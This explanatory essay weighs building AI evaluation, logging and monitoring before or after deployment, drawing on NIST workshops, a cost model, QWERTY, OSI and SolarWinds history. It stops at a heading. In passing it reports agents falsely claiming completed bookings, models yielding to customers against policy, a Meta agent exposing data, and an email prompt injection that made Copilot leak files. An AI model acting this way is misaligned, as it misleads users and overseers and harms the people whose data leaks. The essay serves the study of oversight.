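# Sequencing evaluation and monitoring infrastructure before or after deploying AI systems

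## What evaluation, logging and monitoring are, and what "before deployment" means

People who build or run an AI system can learn how it behaves by testing it, keeping records of what it does, and watching it in use. The infrastructure for this includes test suites, record formats, storage, software that reads the records, and staff who act on the findings. A developer or a government can require this infrastructure before a system goes into use, or let use begin and add it as the need becomes clear. Health agencies and software engineers faced the same choice long before AI companies did, and they did not all make the same one.

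The choice between building this infrastructure before or after deployment matters more for AI agents, in which a language model plans and takes actions over many steps with little human input. A person can read a chatbot's answer and judge it, but an agent may call other programs hundreds of times before it produces anything a person sees, and the record of its steps is lost unless the system logs them.

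### One refund, followed through

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives the system an input and grades the output according to a rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, defines it this way and gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to handle a refund for a frustrated customer.

Before the agent meets a real customer, its developer writes down the task and has a second language model play the customer. Graders check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. They also check the database, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. The developer repeats the task because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed),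 and the lower figure is more useful for a customer-facing agent. The evaluation helps the developer decide whether the agent is ready to deploy.

Once the agent is at work, it needs a log, which is a stored record of what it received, did and produced, with times and identifiers. For the refund, the log would hold the customer's message, the agent's instructions, each call to another program (a "tool call") and each reply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and that deployers, the organisations that put the agent to use, protect the log against tampering.

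A trace is a log that links the steps of one task in order. Suppose the agent pays the wrong person. The payment system's log records a payment, and the identity checker's log records a failed match from some request that afternoon. A trace connects the two entries and shows that the agent received the failed match and paid anyway. *Traccia* (2026) describes a governance platform for AI systems that uses traces to connect separate logs and metrics in this way. If several copies of the agent were running, the investigator also has to know which copy made the payment, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends lasting identifiers for individual instances as well as for models.

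Monitoring is measurement while the system is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it broadly, to include tracking, data collection and repeated testing. For the refund agent, it might mean software that counts refunds above the limit and alerts a person, who decides whether to step in. Anthropic notes that monitoring is reactive, so problems reach users before the developer knows of them. Evaluations can give false confidence when the test does not resemble real use.

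A standard is a specification that several organisations agree to follow. In the refund example, the support software, the payment service and the model may belong to three companies. If each labels its records differently, nobody can follow the task from end to end. In July 2026 a new version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification for connecting models to tools, standardised the names of the fields that carry a trace's identifier. According to AAIF's *agent observability what to track first*, a trace can now follow a tool call from one application into another party's server and on to whatever that server calls next.

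In practice, evaluation, logging and monitoring depend on one another. OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* explains how to evaluate an agent by running graders over traces, the records of its tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how misleading a score can be without the logs behind it. They reviewed the logs of 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, and found that half the tasks were faulty. In nine, the "correct" answer contradicted the airline's own policy. The other 16 had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or the grading. Removing all 25 raised the average chance of an agent passing the same task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%.

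The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give way when a simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade. This ratio is rough because it comes from 13 tasks and relies on a language model's judgement of what counted as giving way. The researchers could make this comparison after the tests only because they had the transcripts.

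### Existing, common, compulsory

People arguing about timing tend to conflate three decisions: whether the infrastructure exists before use begins, whether many organisations share it, and whether anyone is required to have it. Real cases combine these in various ways.

Anthropic first developed its coding tool, Claude Code, using feedback from staff and outside users, and added evaluations later. The team behind Bolt, an AI app builder, started on evaluations when its agent already had many users, and built the system in three months. Each company built its tests for its own use, and no law required them. Everyone who implements the MCP specification uses the same field names, but adopting it is voluntary. AIUC-1, a private certification standard for AI agents, requires logging of the full chain of actions, but only from companies that seek the certificate.

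California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found no standard procedure for reporting on such models, so each company reports in its own way. Vehicle software has rules that are both shared and compulsory. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites the UN's cybersecurity regulation for vehicles and a companion industry standard as already requiring end-to-end traceability, and finds no equivalent for agents in power grids, robotics or communications networks.

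Separating these decisions matters because people often offer a reason for one as a reason for another. If unrecorded evidence is lost for good, a developer should keep logs from the first day. It does not follow that every developer should use the same format, and even less that a legislature should write that format into law. Similarly, the worry that an early format will turn out to be a bad one is a reason to avoid fixing a common format too soon, but not a reason to keep no records.

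### Which date counts as deployment

Deployment means putting a system to real use, which can happen in stages, first with the developer's own staff, then with a few outside customers, then with the public. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after reviewing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend). The model's *System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, and selected outside organisations got access that month. In June the public got access to a different model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. A test that Anthropic ran in March would count as "pre-deployment" if deployment means the release to outside organisations, but as "post-deployment" if it means the release to staff.

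The law does not settle which date matters. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the main American and European rules:

- Under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, to deploy a model is to make it available to a third party, and the duty to publish a transparency report attaches to that event. Both laws also make large developers review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither defines "extensively".
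- A bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, counts only release outside the developer's custody.
- The EU AI Act refers to "putting into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use, so internal use in the EU probably triggers its duties.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, concluded that in most cases one could read "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release. The two state laws, with their narrower definitions, passed later.

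Definitions of "internal" also differ. Kwon and Casper use it for systems available only within the company that made them. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not outsiders can also use it. By their definition, a model that has been on public sale for months enters a new internal deployment when its developer starts using it to work on the next model's training code.

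Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may gradually go from an experiment to something staff rely on daily, as they add tools, permissions and further training, with no single moment that anyone would call deployment. A check required only before deployment does little in such cases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, its surrounding software and its users change. "Before deployment" may then have to mean before each important change, and under both the European code of practice and the American state laws, the company itself largely judges which changes are important.

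### What NIST heard in 2025

Rao and colleagues set out to record what practitioners lack once a system is running. In their report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, the post-deployment period starts fairly early, when a system enters "at least partial working operation". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 experts from federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. The report puts the total at over 250, though these figures add up to 216. The staff also reviewed 87 papers on monitoring, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions.

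Two reviewers sorted the statements from both sources into six categories. The right-hand column below applies each category to the refund agent.

| Category | NIST's question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Whether it still applies the refund policy correctly months after launch |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Whether the payment and identity tools respond, and how quickly |
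| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand why it refused them |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether a customer can trick it into paying |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether it follows consumer and privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether it wrongly refuses some groups more than others |

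Participants complained most directly about missing standards. One described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and others did not know which quantities to measure, or where to report a model's misbehaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Some said the gap persists because good measures depend on the use, and one blamed the lack of common monitoring tools on inconsistent ways of calculating metrics.

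Scattered logs were another barrier, because the parts of an AI system often run on separate machines under separate owners. Biswas notes in one of the reviewed papers that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Privacy promises to business customers can also stop one company from sharing its logs with another.

Participants also struggled to monitor new features as fast as vendors released them. In another reviewed paper, Manheim and colleagues warn that standards written today are unlikely to be adequate in a year.

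These findings have limits. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the number of remarks about a problem does not show how common it is. The literature search stopped at papers released by June 2025, about a year before the MCP field names. The practitioners' complaints also conflict, because they want standards that do not exist in a field where any standard may soon be out of date.

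### The two positions

Some people think the tools must come first, because nobody can go back and record what a system did last month. The Singapore Consensus argues for logging because an agent's chain of actions may be hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* applies the same reasoning to common standards, warning that without early action, the first shared requirement for audit trails will probably follow an incident and the field will have to retrofit. In a report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Srikumar, Chmielinski and colleagues call for public discussion of norms for agent design before deployments scale. Anthropic's guide makes a narrower claim, that a company's own tests "get harder to build the longer you wait", because a team that starts late has to work out from a live system what success was supposed to be.

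Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, apply the position to agents already used in banks and hospitals. They argue that regulators and safety experts assume monitoring that most of these companies do not have. The share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or moving money, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Cybersecurity experts had decades to agree on what to log, and Srikumar and Nguyen doubt that there will be as much time to do so for agents.

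They acknowledge that a bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call while agents signed up new clients would face impractical storage and processing bills, and that other firms would hold much of the data. Automated checks also need extra computing power, and human reviewers get more false alarms than they can handle. So they advise companies to start now and to monitor by risk, heavily for an agent that checks loan applications and lightly for one that summarises meetings. They also want a shared trace format that covers which model ran, which tools it called and what data it touched, with privacy rules in the design from the start. In terms of the three decisions, this means building private infrastructure now and adopting a common standard when the industry can agree on one.

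Some critics argue that developers should confine agents to restricted environments and limit what they can do, rather than focus on monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits are useful but say they work only against failures somebody predicted. Their own advice to rank agents by risk has the same weakness, because it also requires predicting which agents will fail. One of their examples is an attack that used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's files. A company might well have ranked that assistant as low-risk and monitored it lightly. They close by claiming that monitoring always costs more after a breach, but they base this on an analogy with cybersecurity and give no figures.

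The other position is that developers learn what to measure only once a system is in use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, write that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, as data shift, users adapt and people find uses that the developer never intended. They recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists found that its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Both sides had data to support them because they defined fairness differently. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give a related reason for caution about early standards. Most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems,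 they write, and the technology moves too fast for a stable scientific consensus. OpenAI has used the same reasoning to defend giving new models to a few users first.

Few people on this side recommend deploying without evaluation or monitoring. Vadlamani and colleagues want audits both during and after development, but they doubt that anyone can write the right list of measurements in advance. Mythos Preview is a good example. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic held a new 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model as an agent, and the most worrying behaviours appeared only afterwards, in internal use. That use was monitored, though, so the other side can cite the episode too.

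Much of the disagreement seems to be about how much a company can usefully record before it knows what it is looking for. If it can keep complete traces, it can choose its measurements later and run them over old records, as Kirgis and colleagues did with the airline tasks. If cost or privacy forces it to keep only part of them, it has to choose which part early, with little experience to guide it. Kirgis and colleagues take a middle position on common formats. They think the current variety of logging tools is valuable in the short run because it keeps the field from settling too early on an inferior approach, but that log analysis cannot be reliable or reproducible until the formats work together.

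## How timing changes the cost, and how incompatible tools become entrenched

Suppose the company with the refund agent launches it without traces and decides a year later that it needs them. Its engineers have to change code that customers use every day. The payment service and the identity checker have been keeping logs in different formats, so somebody has to write software that translates between them. Support staff who learned to investigate complaints with one set of tools have to learn another. If the contract with the payment company doesn't cover handing over records, the company has to renegotiate it when the payment company knows how hard it would be to replace. The company also can't recover traces from the first year, because they were never recorded.

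Only part of this cost comes from adding the tools late. Staff need training whenever the tools arrive, and a company that trains them early on a tool it later drops will have to train them again. The work of translation and code changes grows with the number of systems already running, and the price of a new contract depends on which side needs the other more. The lost records may have been worth nothing if the agent behaved well all year, or a great deal if it was paying the wrong people and customers only began to complain in the tenth month.

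### Eight tools, 28 links

If n tools each have their own format and every tool has to exchange records with every other, they need n(n − 1)/2 links to translate between formats. With one shared format, each tool needs a single adapter, a piece of software that converts between the tool's own format and the shared one. Three tools need three links or three adapters, eight tools need 28 links or eight adapters, and twenty tools need 190 links or 20 adapters.

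The shared arrangement also requires less maintenance. When one of the eight tools changes its format, engineers have to repair one adapter, compared with seven links under the pairwise arrangement. Adding a ninth tool requires one new adapter instead of eight new links.

Twenty-eight is an upper limit, though, because few organisations need to link every pair. If seven tools all send their records to the eighth, a central dashboard, seven links are enough and no standard is necessary. A shared format can also lose information. If it has no field for "the agent received a failed identity match", the adapter drops that detail, while a direct link between two tools might have kept it. And where several shared formats compete, as they now do for AI agents' logs, a company that supports two of them needs sixteen adapters for its eight tools.

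This arithmetic is the same whether a company writes its eight adapters in the first year or the fifth. But delay matters because by the fifth year the company may have fifteen or twenty of the pairwise links, each working well enough that nobody wants to pay to replace it.

### When early is cheaper

A small model helps to show what the decision depends on. Its numbers are an illustration and no study stands behind them.

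Let e be the cost of fitting a standard into one system before launch and r the cost of fitting it afterwards. Let L be what the organisation loses because it has no records of the unobserved period. The early standard may turn out to be the wrong one, with probability p, and then the organisation pays w to take it out and fit another. On average, early integration costs e + pw and late integration costs r + L, so early is cheaper when

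e + pw < r + L.

With e = 1, r = 3, L = 1 and w = 4, the condition is 1 + 4p < 4, which holds when p is below 0.75. So on these numbers it pays to integrate early even if the standard is more likely than not to be wrong. The reason is that the organisation pays for rework only some of the time, while the one that waits pays for the late integration and the missing records for certain. The threshold in general is (r + L − e)/w, and it moves a good deal:

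| Situation | L | w | Early is cheaper when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
| The missing records had no value | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| A serious failure went unrecorded | 3 | 4 | any value (threshold 1.25) |
| Rework is cheap | 1 | 2 | any value (threshold 1.5) |
| Rework is expensive | 1 | 8 | 0.375 |
| Rework is expensive and the records had no value | 0 | 8 | 0.25 |

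The model assumes that an organisation that waits gets the right standard, which favours waiting. But committees can spend years on a standard and still choose badly. If the late standard is wrong with probability q, and replacing it also costs w, the starting numbers favour early integration whenever p − q is below 0.75. Waiting helps only to the extent that what people learn in the meantime makes the later standard more likely to be right.

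Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a third option, which is to start logging now and adopt a shared format later. If private logging costs 1 and converting to the shared format costs 2, the total is 3. That is less than the cost of waiting, which is 4 whatever the value of p, and less than the cost of the early standard when p is above 0.5. However, conversion can recover only what the private log contained, and until then no other company's tools can read it. The total should also include storage, which US federal agencies had to budget for when they added logging after the SolarWinds breach.

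### Do late fixes cost a hundred times more?

The starting numbers make late integration three times as expensive as early integration, a ratio many software engineers would call far too low. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published the best-known figures in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), using data from large systems of the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs, the telephone company GTE and the defence contractor TRW. For large projects, the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold from the first phase to the last phase before delivery. It rose less steeply in his data for small projects. The usual explanation is that one mistaken sentence in a requirements document leads to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user manual, all of which have to change.

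Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found thin evidence for this belief. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or to related work by Boehm. They identified nine sources with data from real projects, but could seldom get the underlying numbers. A NASA report listed nine "studies" of the effect, of which one used real project data and four were fictitious examples. Companies reported large ratios, such as 117 and 137 to one at IBM and Toshiba for errors fixed after delivery in large projects, but no raw data that anyone could check. Other reports gave much smaller ratios. At NASA's Johnson centre, for example, some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Still, when the researchers surveyed practitioners on eleven software "laws", the one they agreed with most was that requirements errors are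 cheapest to fix early.

The researchers then tested the effect on 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. All the projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time by the minute and record the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The median project had a team of six and lasted 61 days. For each task that removed defects, such as a design inspection or a test, the researchers divided the time spent by the number of defects found. They then compared fixing times for defects introduced in the same phase but removed in different ones, counting a difference only if it was statistically significant at 99% confidence and larger than a small effect.

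The table gives the median minutes per defect.

| Where the defect arose | First check | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases passed the researchers' test. The only increase that did was for defects from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. The results for the slowest fixes were similar.

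This is good evidence against a hundredfold rise as a general law, but weaker evidence that delay has no effect on fixing times. Those times varied so widely that the study could have missed a moderate effect. The slowest tenth of requirements defects took at least 42 minutes each at the first review and at least 126 in system testing, and even that difference was not statistically significant. The teams were also unusually disciplined, removing 44% of defects before they wrote any code. Two of the four researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that promotes the method.

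The data stop before delivery, which is a larger problem for anyone deciding when to add monitoring. The researchers argue that earlier papers found steep rises well before delivery, so a general effect should have appeared in their own data. That seems a fair reply to those papers, but it is little help in judging changes to a system that customers depend on. Adding logging is also a different job from fixing a bug.

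The study leaves r uncertain, so the model can also be run with lower values. With r = 1.5 and the other numbers unchanged, early integration is better only when p is below 0.375. If late integration costs the same as early integration (r = 1), the threshold falls to 0.25, and the whole advantage of starting early comes from the records it saves. The case for early logging because evidence disappears therefore doesn't depend on Boehm's curve, but the case for an early common standard because retrofits are prohibitively expensive probably does.

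### Logging added when a prototype becomes a product

*It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what this work involves, based on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with 13 machine-learning practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. Most machine-learning prototypes start in a notebook, a document in which a person runs small blocks of code and looks at each result before going on. Once the code runs automatically, nobody is monitoring it this way, and the team has to build replacements: logs stored in a database, alerts, checks that stop the process when the data look wrong, and audit trails that link each prediction to its inputs.

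Shome and colleagues call the postponed work "oversight debt". They consider it unavoidable for anyone who prototypes in notebooks, however tidy the code, and warn that organisations which budget only for cleaning up code will underestimate the work. Some interviewees described the effects of late or missing monitoring. One team changed a database query without telling the operations staff, and the resulting error came "close to millions of euros in damages". The team added automatic alerts afterwards. Another interviewee said that any change to an older system that earns revenue has to go through user studies and trials on live traffic so that nobody breaks it, which is the kind of cost that r stands for.

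The interviews also give a good reason to wait. Teams abandon or repurpose many prototypes, and logging work on an abandoned prototype is wasted. To include this in the model, suppose that only a share s of prototypes ship, and that the organisation bears the costs of late integration, lost records and rework only when one does. Building early then costs less when e + spw < s(r + L). With the starting numbers, a team that ships half its prototypes should build early only if p is below 0.5. A team that ships a quarter of them should never build early, since doing so costs at least 1 and waiting costs 1 on average. This argues against building everything at the prototype stage, but it doesn't apply once a team has decided to ship and has not yet launched.

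Interviewees also said that machine-learning technology shifts every three or four years, so tests written around one framework may need rework even if the team chose well. One interviewee who handled sensitive client data could not store any information, so starting earlier would not have saved any records.

The researchers recruited thirteen people through their own networks and social media, so the accounts cannot show how common any of this is. The study did not measure hours or money, and much of the work the participants described happened before launch. There are a few anecdotes about adding logging to a system already in use, but no figure for r.

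### Why people keep a format they would not choose again

The model assumes that someone pays for rework once. In practice, organisations often skip the rework and keep the old format, even after a better one appears. A format or tool is entrenched when switching would cost its users more than keeping it.

Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome of a process depends on the events along the way, including accidents. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter by trial and error so that its type bars would jam less often, and mechanics at Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 such machines. Rivals soon offered other keyboards, some on machines with no type bars to jam,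 but by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

David attributes this to three features of the market that came with touch typing. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its layout. Second, each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each typist who learned it gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Third, changing a typewriter's keys was cheaper than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

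Log formats seem to share all three features. A dashboard works only with the field names it expects. Each new user of a format gives toolmakers more reason to support it. A company with three years of stored records, a few hundred alerts and a team trained to read them cannot change format as cheaply as a new supplier can. Railways are perhaps a closer parallel, because their traffic crosses between companies, as an agent's tool calls do. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* notes that new railways nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured a different one.

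*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In a simple version of the argument, companies choose between two log formats, A and B, one after another in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, in each case by ten points of value, and every existing user of a format adds one point to it. At first each company takes its favourite, but eventually chance puts one format, say A, more than ten users ahead. From then on, even companies that prefer B do better with A, so every later company chooses A. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the merits of the formats. Arthur concludes that the result may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily change it.

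Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis, have disputed the keyboard story for decades. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that QWERTY was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have managed in 1873.

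Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, make the more general objection that a choice's persistence doesn't prove a market failure. They distinguish three situations that people often confuse. A choice can persist and do no harm. It can persist and turn out to be regrettable, though nobody could have known better at the time. Or it can persist even though a better outcome is feasible, people could know this, and the gain would exceed the full cost of changing, including the cost of administering the policy that brings the change about. Only the last is a market failure. They find no convincing example of it in private markets, where someone can usually make money by fixing an expensive mistake. David's answer for typewriters was that an employer who paid to retrain typists would lose the investment when the typists moved to another firm.

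For log formats, the lesson I would draw from the dispute is fairly narrow: 

a format that many companies adopt will probably stay, and whether its staying does much harm has to be worked out case by case. Liebowitz and Margolis add that less is known outside private markets. That matters here, because when a government writes a format into law, a competitor cannot make money by offering a better one.

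### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called the underlying problem the "dilemma of control." While a technology is new, people could change it easily but cannot yet see what needs changing. By the time they can see it, the technology has become part of so much else that change is slow and expensive. The dilemma is about technologies in general, and it applies to monitoring standards as well as to the systems they monitor.

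In terms of the model, p falls over time while the cost of integration rises. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that rework costs 4 throughout:

| When the organisation adopts the standard | Integration | Chance it is wrong | Lost records | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 4.2 |
| One year later | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Three years later | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

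The best moment here falls between the first and last rows, so an organisation that compared only those two would miss it. Nobody knows the real curves in advance, which is Collingridge's point. He advised preferring decisions whose errors show up quickly and cost little to correct. For a log format, this might mean adding version numbers, leaving room for optional fields, and keeping the raw records so that engineers can convert them again. All of these lower w, and in the earlier table, early integration is better at w = 2 whatever the chance of error.

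### OSI, required before it was widely used

*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how the US government required a common networking standard early and later dropped the requirement. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization set up a committee for a project called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), to design a full set of protocols, or rules, by which computers from any maker could exchange data. Its rival was TCP/IP, the protocols that the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was funding and that the internet still uses.

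Any interested party could join the OSI committees, and hundreds of engineers did. Computer scientists wanted each packet of data to travel on its own, while telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a connection first. The committees put both designs into the standard, which made it bigger and more complicated. IBM's representatives kept the talks in line with the company's interests. Even so, by the mid-1980s governments and large computer makers had committed to OSI, and in 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move from TCP/IP to OSI.

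The federal purchasing rule was the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP, which picked out one consistent set of options from the OSI standards. NIST published the first version in 1988. According to *GOSIP Overview*, the government adopted it as a federal standard on 15 February 1989 and began to enforce it on 15 August 1990. *Explaining the Role of GOSIP* (Cerf and Mills, 1990) reported that in the same month TCP/IP had a large base of users, that many vendors were selling or developing OSI products that met the rule but few of these were in use, and that the OSI standards for routing, network management and directories were unfinished. Vinton Cerf had helped design TCP/IP and was hardly neutral, but Kevin Mills worked at NIST, which ran GOSIP.

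They also explained that the rule covered new networks and major upgrades, and that agencies did not have to retrofit existing networks. Agencies could still buy other protocols for the same network. The head of an agency could grant a waiver, and NIST could not enforce the rule.

Use of TCP/IP kept growing. *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner, 1994), a column by a member of the group that steers internet standards, gives this as the reason the government set up a panel to reconsider its OSI requirement. The panel's nine federal staff concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST, *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel*, 1994). They advised agencies to choose protocols based on interoperability, existing equipment, cost and the products on the market. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards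 Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement, which had been in force for less than five years. The trade publication Tech Monitor reported observers as saying that most of the OSI technology agencies bought under the rule was never unwrapped. The observers were unnamed and gave no count, so the report is better evidence of opinion at the time than of actual use.

The rule probably failed partly because it came too early. But the committees were also slow for reasons unrelated to the rule's timing, waivers made the rule easy to avoid, and the government was funding the competing protocol, TCP/IP. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency had subsidised researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the University of California's version of Unix. An agency could get working TCP/IP software while parts of OSI were still drafts.

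TCP/IP also spread partly because ARPA required it. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its own network, the ARPANET, which had been running since 1969, and contractors had to adopt TCP/IP or lose their connection. This retrofit of a live network worked. ARPA controlled the network, the community was small, and the Defense Department had published the protocols as standards in 1980. GOSIP, by contrast, had to cover the whole federal government while some of the standards were unfinished and the products were not yet in wide use.

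The government had reason to choose OSI at the time. The managers of the government-funded internet backbone barred commercial traffic until 1992, and Russell writes that for businesses wanting to connect different makers' computers, OSI was "the only game in town". In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, much of the mistake was visible only afterwards. But the gaps that Cerf and Mills listed were visible when the rule took effect, and delaying it until the standards were finished and the products were more widely used would have avoided them.

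The protocols that won have also been hard to change. By 1992 engineers knew that TCP/IP had limits in routing and addressing that its designers had not foreseen. Several leaders of the internet community suggested considering an OSI protocol to replace the current version, but engineers at a meeting that July shouted the idea down and removed those leaders. The community defined its own successor, IPv6, in 1996. Russell reports that seventeen years later it carried about 1% of global internet traffic.

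## Logging added to US federal systems after the SolarWinds breach

US federal agencies largely decided for themselves which logs to keep and for how long until 2021, when the White House imposed a common rule after attackers had spent months inside some agencies' networks. With GOSIP, by contrast, the government had required a standard before many products for it were in use. The logging retrofit is unusually well documented because an audit followed in 2023 and a replacement rule in 2026.

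### What the investigators were missing

Many federal agencies managed their networks with Orion, software made by the company SolarWinds. In a campaign that began in September 2019, attackers broke into SolarWinds and planted malicious code in Orion, which gave them a way into its customers' systems. On 13 December 2020, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, ordered those agencies to disconnect the affected versions.

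CISA also made agencies report whether they had enough data to work out what had happened over the previous 180 days. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published the answers from 23 large civilian agencies in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Eleven said they had enough data and six said they did not. One could not answer, and the other five left the question blank or called it not applicable. Fourteen agencies reported seeing no unusual activity. GAO did not say whether any of these were among the six without enough data, but such a report is weak evidence from an agency that kept few records.

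Officials told GAO that some agencies had kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others had kept none. An agency with 180 days of logs on 13 December 2020 had records going back only to mid-June, and the attackers had been in agencies' networks for months before anyone noticed. Twelve agencies gave GAO their reviews of lessons learned, and eight of those said that gaps in their logs and network coverage had kept them from responding quickly. This is the loss from missing records, L in the earlier cost model, and GAO did not estimate it in dollars.

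### Four tiers in two years

In May 2021 an executive order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, to write requirements for logging. The result was memorandum M-21-31, signed that August by OMB's acting director, Shalanda Young. Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, ranked kinds of log by how useful they are for detecting attacks, from criticality 0 (the most useful) to criticality 3. Agencies then had to climb through four tiers:

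| Tier | Logs the agency had to keep | Other main duties | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Some criticality 0 logs missing | None | None |
| EL1, basic | All of criticality 0 | Common timestamps, central collection, protection against tampering, access for CISA and the FBI | 27 August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | Criticality 0 to 2 | Publish the structure of logs from government-built software | 27 February 2023 |
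| EL3, advanced | All | Automated response plans, software that flags unusual behaviour by users | 27 August 2023 |

Federal agencies had to keep nearly every kind of log for twelve months in active storage, where analysts can search it immediately, and eighteen months in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower. They had to keep recordings of full network traffic for only 72 hours.

The first tier alone required a lot of work. Criticality 0 included logs of user accounts, email filtering, website look-ups, firewalls, the main cloud services, and Windows, Mac and Linux operating systems. Every component of an agency had to comply before the agency could leave tier zero. Timestamps had to follow one format, precise to the millisecond, and agencies had to convert records from products that used a different format before storing them. This is the adapter work described in the last section,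 and agencies had to do it for software they had been running for years.

OMB therefore required agencies to keep logs and to include certain common features in them. Guidance had existed before, and Young told the Commerce Department to write the new requirements into the next revision of NIST's guide to log management. *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* (2026), a legal commentary from Mondaq, described that guide as having gone two decades without a meaningful update.

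### What GAO found when the deadline passed

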